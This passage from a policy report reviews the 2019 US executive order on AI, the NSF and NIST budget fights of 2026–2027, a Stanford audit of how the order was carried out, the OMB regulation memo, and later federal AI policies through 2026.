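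Democrats objected to cuts in the institutions that AI research depends on, but did not directly dispute that claim. Before Kratsios testified, Haley Stevens of Michigan had said that the 2026 request would cut $325 million from NIST and 500 jobs from its laboratory programme, hindering the agency's work on AI. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said that NIST had fired more than 400 people and that NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios replied that he did not know the details at NIST, but that agencies should have the team best able to do their work. Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon saw a "disconnect" between the administration's AI plan and its cuts to research and training, and George Whitesides of California said he feared "another catastrophic presidential budget for American science".

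Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026) reports that several members worried that the 2026 request would leave agencies without enough money to carry out the AI plan. If AI researchers rely on the same laboratories, students and grant officers as everyone else, cuts to other parts of the budget could still harm AI research even when AI funding is protected.

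Congress largely declined to make the cuts. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives NSF's 2026 appropriation as $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than the year before. NIST's rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but nearly all of the increase was for one-time projects that Congress had chosen. Excluding those projects, NIST's appropriation rose 2 percent.

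The administration's 2027 request went further:

| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | $8,750.0 million | $3,963.2 million | −54.7% |
| NIST, total | $1,847.1 million | $853.9 million | −53.8% |
| NIST, AI measurement and standards | $56.0 million | $73.0 million | +30% |

Excluding the one-time projects, the cut to NIST would be about 28 percent. NIST would do more work on AI, mainly by expanding the centre that evaluates advanced AI models, and less on quantum science and biotechnology.

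Under the request, AI would receive $655.2 million at NSF, about a sixth of the agency's budget. The House Science Committee notes that this is less than NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025, but AI would lose far less than other fields. NSF expects to fund only 7 percent of all competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. A 2022 law had authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027, almost five times the request.

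Some new money came from Trump's tax and spending law, which Congress passed in July 2025. It gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and the department's nuclear weapons agency $115 million for AI in national security. That November, the administration launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, without a defined budget. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science, drawing the money from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. He said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. On that description, most of the $5 billion would be reallocated money.

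Members also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up, and about large gaps between NSF's planned spending for 2026 and the money it had allocated. He said he was not aware of the details.

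## Were the instructions carried out, and what survives in later policy?

A year after Trump signed the order, the White House listed achievements and reported "critical progress" in carrying it out. In late 2022, researchers at Stanford University checked the order line by line and found public evidence that the government had met 9 of 23 requirements.

### The White House's account

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists several firsts. In August 2019 NIST published the first federal plan for work on AI standards. In September the government published its first count of civilian AI research spending, and in January 2020 the White House released draft principles for regulating AI. The White House had asked the public in July 2019 which federal data sets AI researchers needed. All four steps were responses to specific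 instructions in the order.

Many of the other examples predate the order. They include a drone-testing programme from October 2017, an apprenticeship order from June 2017 and the April 2018 approval of a device that uses AI to detect diabetic eye disease.

The account is vaguer about unfinished work. A report to the President on cloud computing and OMB's memorandum on regulation were both due in August 2019. Six months later, agencies were still "identifying ways" to use the cloud better, and the memorandum was still a draft.

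The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that "increased investments are needed to continue America's lead", and pointed to the President's new proposal to double civilian AI research funding. Castro and other critics had called for such a proposal a year earlier.

### The Stanford audit

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho published their audit in December 2022 as a Stanford HAI white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. A peer-reviewed version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, followed in 2023. The audit covered the 2019 order and two measures from 2020: Executive Order 13960, on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act.

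The researchers divided each measure into separate instructions, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider", and searched for public evidence that officials had followed them. They coded each one as implemented, not implemented or unknown. Where an instruction was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

For the 2019 order, they coded 9 of the 23 requirements (39 percent) as implemented, 13 (57 percent) as unknown, and one as not met. Agencies may have acted on some of the unknown requirements without saying so publicly. The plan for protecting America's advantage in AI, for example, may be classified.

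Five of the 11 requirements with deadlines had been implemented, at least three of them late. The table shows four of those five, plus the Agency AI Plans.

| Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's standards plan | 10 August 2019 | Published 9 August 2019 |
| Public notice on federal data | 12 May 2019 | Published July 2019 |
| Report on cloud computing | 10 August 2019 | About 16 months late |
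| OMB's memorandum on regulation | 10 August 2019 | Issued 17 November 2020 |
| Agency AI Plans | 17 May 2021 | 5 of 41 agencies by November 2022 |

The audit's most prominent figure, "fewer than 40 percent", covers all three measures together, and the 2023 paper is inconsistent about it. The text gives the number implemented as 11 of 45, "or roughly 27 percent", but 11 of 45 is 24 percent. The percentages for the separate measures imply 12, which is 27 percent. The summary table also appears to have its "implemented" and "not implemented" headings swapped. As printed, it shows agencies carrying out two-thirds of the AI in Government Act, although according to the text they missed all four of the Act's deadlines. With the headings corrected, the 2019 order had the highest implementation rate, at 39 percent, compared with 17 percent for the Act and 13 percent for Executive Order 13960.

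A requirement that Lawrence and colleagues coded as implemented may still have changed little. They accepted the yearly spending reports and related documents as evidence that agencies were prioritizing AI in their research budgets, but readers cannot tell from such reports whether the agencies did more AI research.

### What OMB told regulators

OMB issued its memorandum on regulation two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election and, as FedScoop (2020) noted, nearly 21 months after the order. Russell Vought, then OMB's director, signed the memorandum.

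*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) covered AI outside the federal government and concentrated on "narrow" systems, which perform specialised tasks. Vought told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard" and to compare the risks of an AI system with the risks of doing without it. For example, the rules should presumably allow a system that makes some mistakes reading X-rays but fewer than the current method.

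Vought said agencies should consider a new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Otherwise they could do nothing, grant waivers, run pilot programmes or rely on voluntary standards. He also set out ten principles for agencies to weigh, including public participation, fairness, disclosure and safety.

A short passage of the memorandum covered state laws. Agencies could sometimes use their existing authority to address "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that prevented a national market, but they should consider not regulating at all where a uniform national standard was not essential. The memorandum could not override a state law by itself, because an agency needs authority from Congress to do that.

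Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, published that December, praised the memorandum for fitting regulation to each industry and reserving the strongest protections for the riskiest systems. It objected mainly that the ten principles worked as a checklist agencies had to complete before writing any rule. It argued that regulators already needed to do more about hiring algorithms, medical devices and self-driving cars. It suggested that the memorandum's most valuable contribution might be requiring agencies to produce plans.

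### The missing agency plans

Each Agency AI Plan had to list the laws that specifically allowed the agency to regulate AI, the information on AI that the agency collected from the companies it oversaw, and any regulatory barriers that companies and others had identified. OMB also asked agencies to include any rules they were considering, and supplied a template.

By November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from only 5 of 41 agencies: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development. The Transportation Department, whose agencies regulate aircraft and car safety, had not published one, and neither had Commerce, Homeland Security, or Housing and Urban Development.

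The total of 41 is the researchers' own approximation. They asked a member of the Select Committee which agencies the order covered but got no answer, so they counted the main departments and agencies with regulatory powers, including 19 independent regulators. Vought had addressed his memorandum to independent regulators too, although the order may not bind them. None of the five plans came from these regulators, and without them the result is 5 of 22, still less than a quarter.

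The plans varied widely. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. Health and Human Services identified 11 laws that directly or indirectly allowed it to regulate AI, more than 32 active collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 regulatory barriers and 4 planned regulatory actions. Lawrence and colleagues doubted that every agency had made a serious attempt to identify its powers. "None" may have been a fair answer to some of the questions for the Energy Department, which does much more AI research than regulation, but it is harder to believe that the Transportation Department had nothing to report.

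The Trump and Biden administrations share responsibility for the missing plans. The plans were due four months after Joe Biden took office, and his administration failed to collect them. But if OMB had issued its memorandum on time, they would have been due in February 2020, almost a year before Trump left office.

### Why so little happened

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of resources, a lack of leadership and too little capacity in the agencies, made worse by vague instructions. They wrote that agencies may see such requirements as "unfunded mandates", and that Congress should pay for technical staff if capacity was the problem. By one estimate they cite, less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry.

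This fits West's 2019 prediction that agencies with few AI specialists and little money would struggle to respond. But the researchers did not test whether better-funded agencies complied more often, so their explanation is an inference. They acknowledged that agencies may also neglect tasks far from their main work, or give less weight to the orders of a president who is about to leave. The last explanation suits the Agency AI Plans particularly well, since OMB requested them after the election.

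Some of the evidence suggests that leadership mattered more than money. After the white paper appeared, eight agencies either published the inventories of AI uses that Executive Order 13960 required or explained why they had none to report. According to Lawrence and colleagues, all but one of the agencies that published inventories belonged to a group whose financial management is subject to extra OMB authority. Publicity and White House pressure seem a likelier cause than extra funding in so short a time.

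The researchers also cautioned that their percentages count minor and major instructions equally. They knew of few comparable studies outside AI, so they could not say whether agencies carry out AI orders less well than other orders.

### What descends from the order

No president appears to have revoked the 2019 order, so it remains in force. Most of its one-off tasks are finished or years overdue. Its standing instructions still apply, including those to treat AI as a research priority and to favour it when allocating time on government computers.

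Three later developments have a documented connection to the order, the first of which is NIST's work on standards. In its 2019 plan, NIST told agencies how to take part in setting AI standards while letting private industry lead, and Vought directed agencies to use the plan.

The 2019 order gave NIST an early role in AI policy, but the agency's best-known later work on AI has other origins. In the National AI Initiative Act, Congress told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. The Biden administration founded the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. By August 2026 the centre had published evaluations of several, including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

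OMB's memorandum on regulation is a direct product of the order, but its main follow-up, the set of agency plans, mostly failed to appear.

The initiative's third line of effort has lasted best. In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), which states that it is "in alignment with" the 2019 order. It set nine principles for the government's own use of AI and told most civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use it.

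Compliance was poor at first. According to Lawrence and colleagues, 23 of the 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI had no published inventory by late 2022. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, although the agency had described it on a public website.

Congress then made the inventories a legal requirement in the defence bill for 2023, and Trump's second administration kept them. In April 2025 OMB told agencies to continue updating them every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set a deadline of 22 December 2025 and covered AI that agencies were preparing, testing or using, or had retired.

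Other rules on government AI come from Biden's administration. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* compares OMB's April 2025 memoranda with the Biden memoranda they replaced. The new memoranda kept the idea of special safeguards for high-impact systems, but dropped some uses from the list of covered uses and moved the deadline for agencies to comply or shut a system down from December 2024 to April 2026.

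### Later policies that resemble it

Biden issued a much longer order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

Three days later, Trump signed a new order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The 2019 order had used the same verbs, but with "leadership" instead of "dominance". The two aims are clearly related, but the new order mainly required officials to undo Biden's policies and write an action plan within 180 days. It did not renew the unfinished tasks from 2019.

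The administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It covers many of the same subjects as the 2019 order, including research, data, computing, training and standards, and adds energy, data centres and exports. Stanford scholars criticised it for lacking timelines and funding pathways, a complaint similar to those made about the 2019 order.

The Wilson Center checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence in August 2026:

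| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The Wilson Center's results are not directly comparable with Stanford's, because the Wilson Center gave credit for partial work and examined the plan after 13 months, while Stanford examined the 2019 order after nearly four years. But both audits found officials better at producing documents than at longer tasks. The Wilson Center found that departments did best when they could comply by issuing a document, and less well when success depended on construction, appropriations or cooperation between agencies. It recommended that Congress provide lasting authority and money where executive action was not enough.

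The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 is more concrete than the 2019 order because it directs the Energy Department to build a specific system for AI-assisted science. But like the 2019 order, it came without a defined budget.

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws addresses a concern that also appears in the 2020 memorandum, but it goes much further. Vought had only allowed agencies to use their existing powers against burdensome state laws. The new order set up a process for identifying state policies to challenge and linked it to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In March, according to the Wilson Center, the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection and zoning. The December order strongly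 resembles the 2020 memorandum, but it grew out of the administration's 2025 policy and did not depend on the earlier document.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Also in June, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. The 2019 order contains nothing similar, since the only models it asked agencies to share were the government's own.
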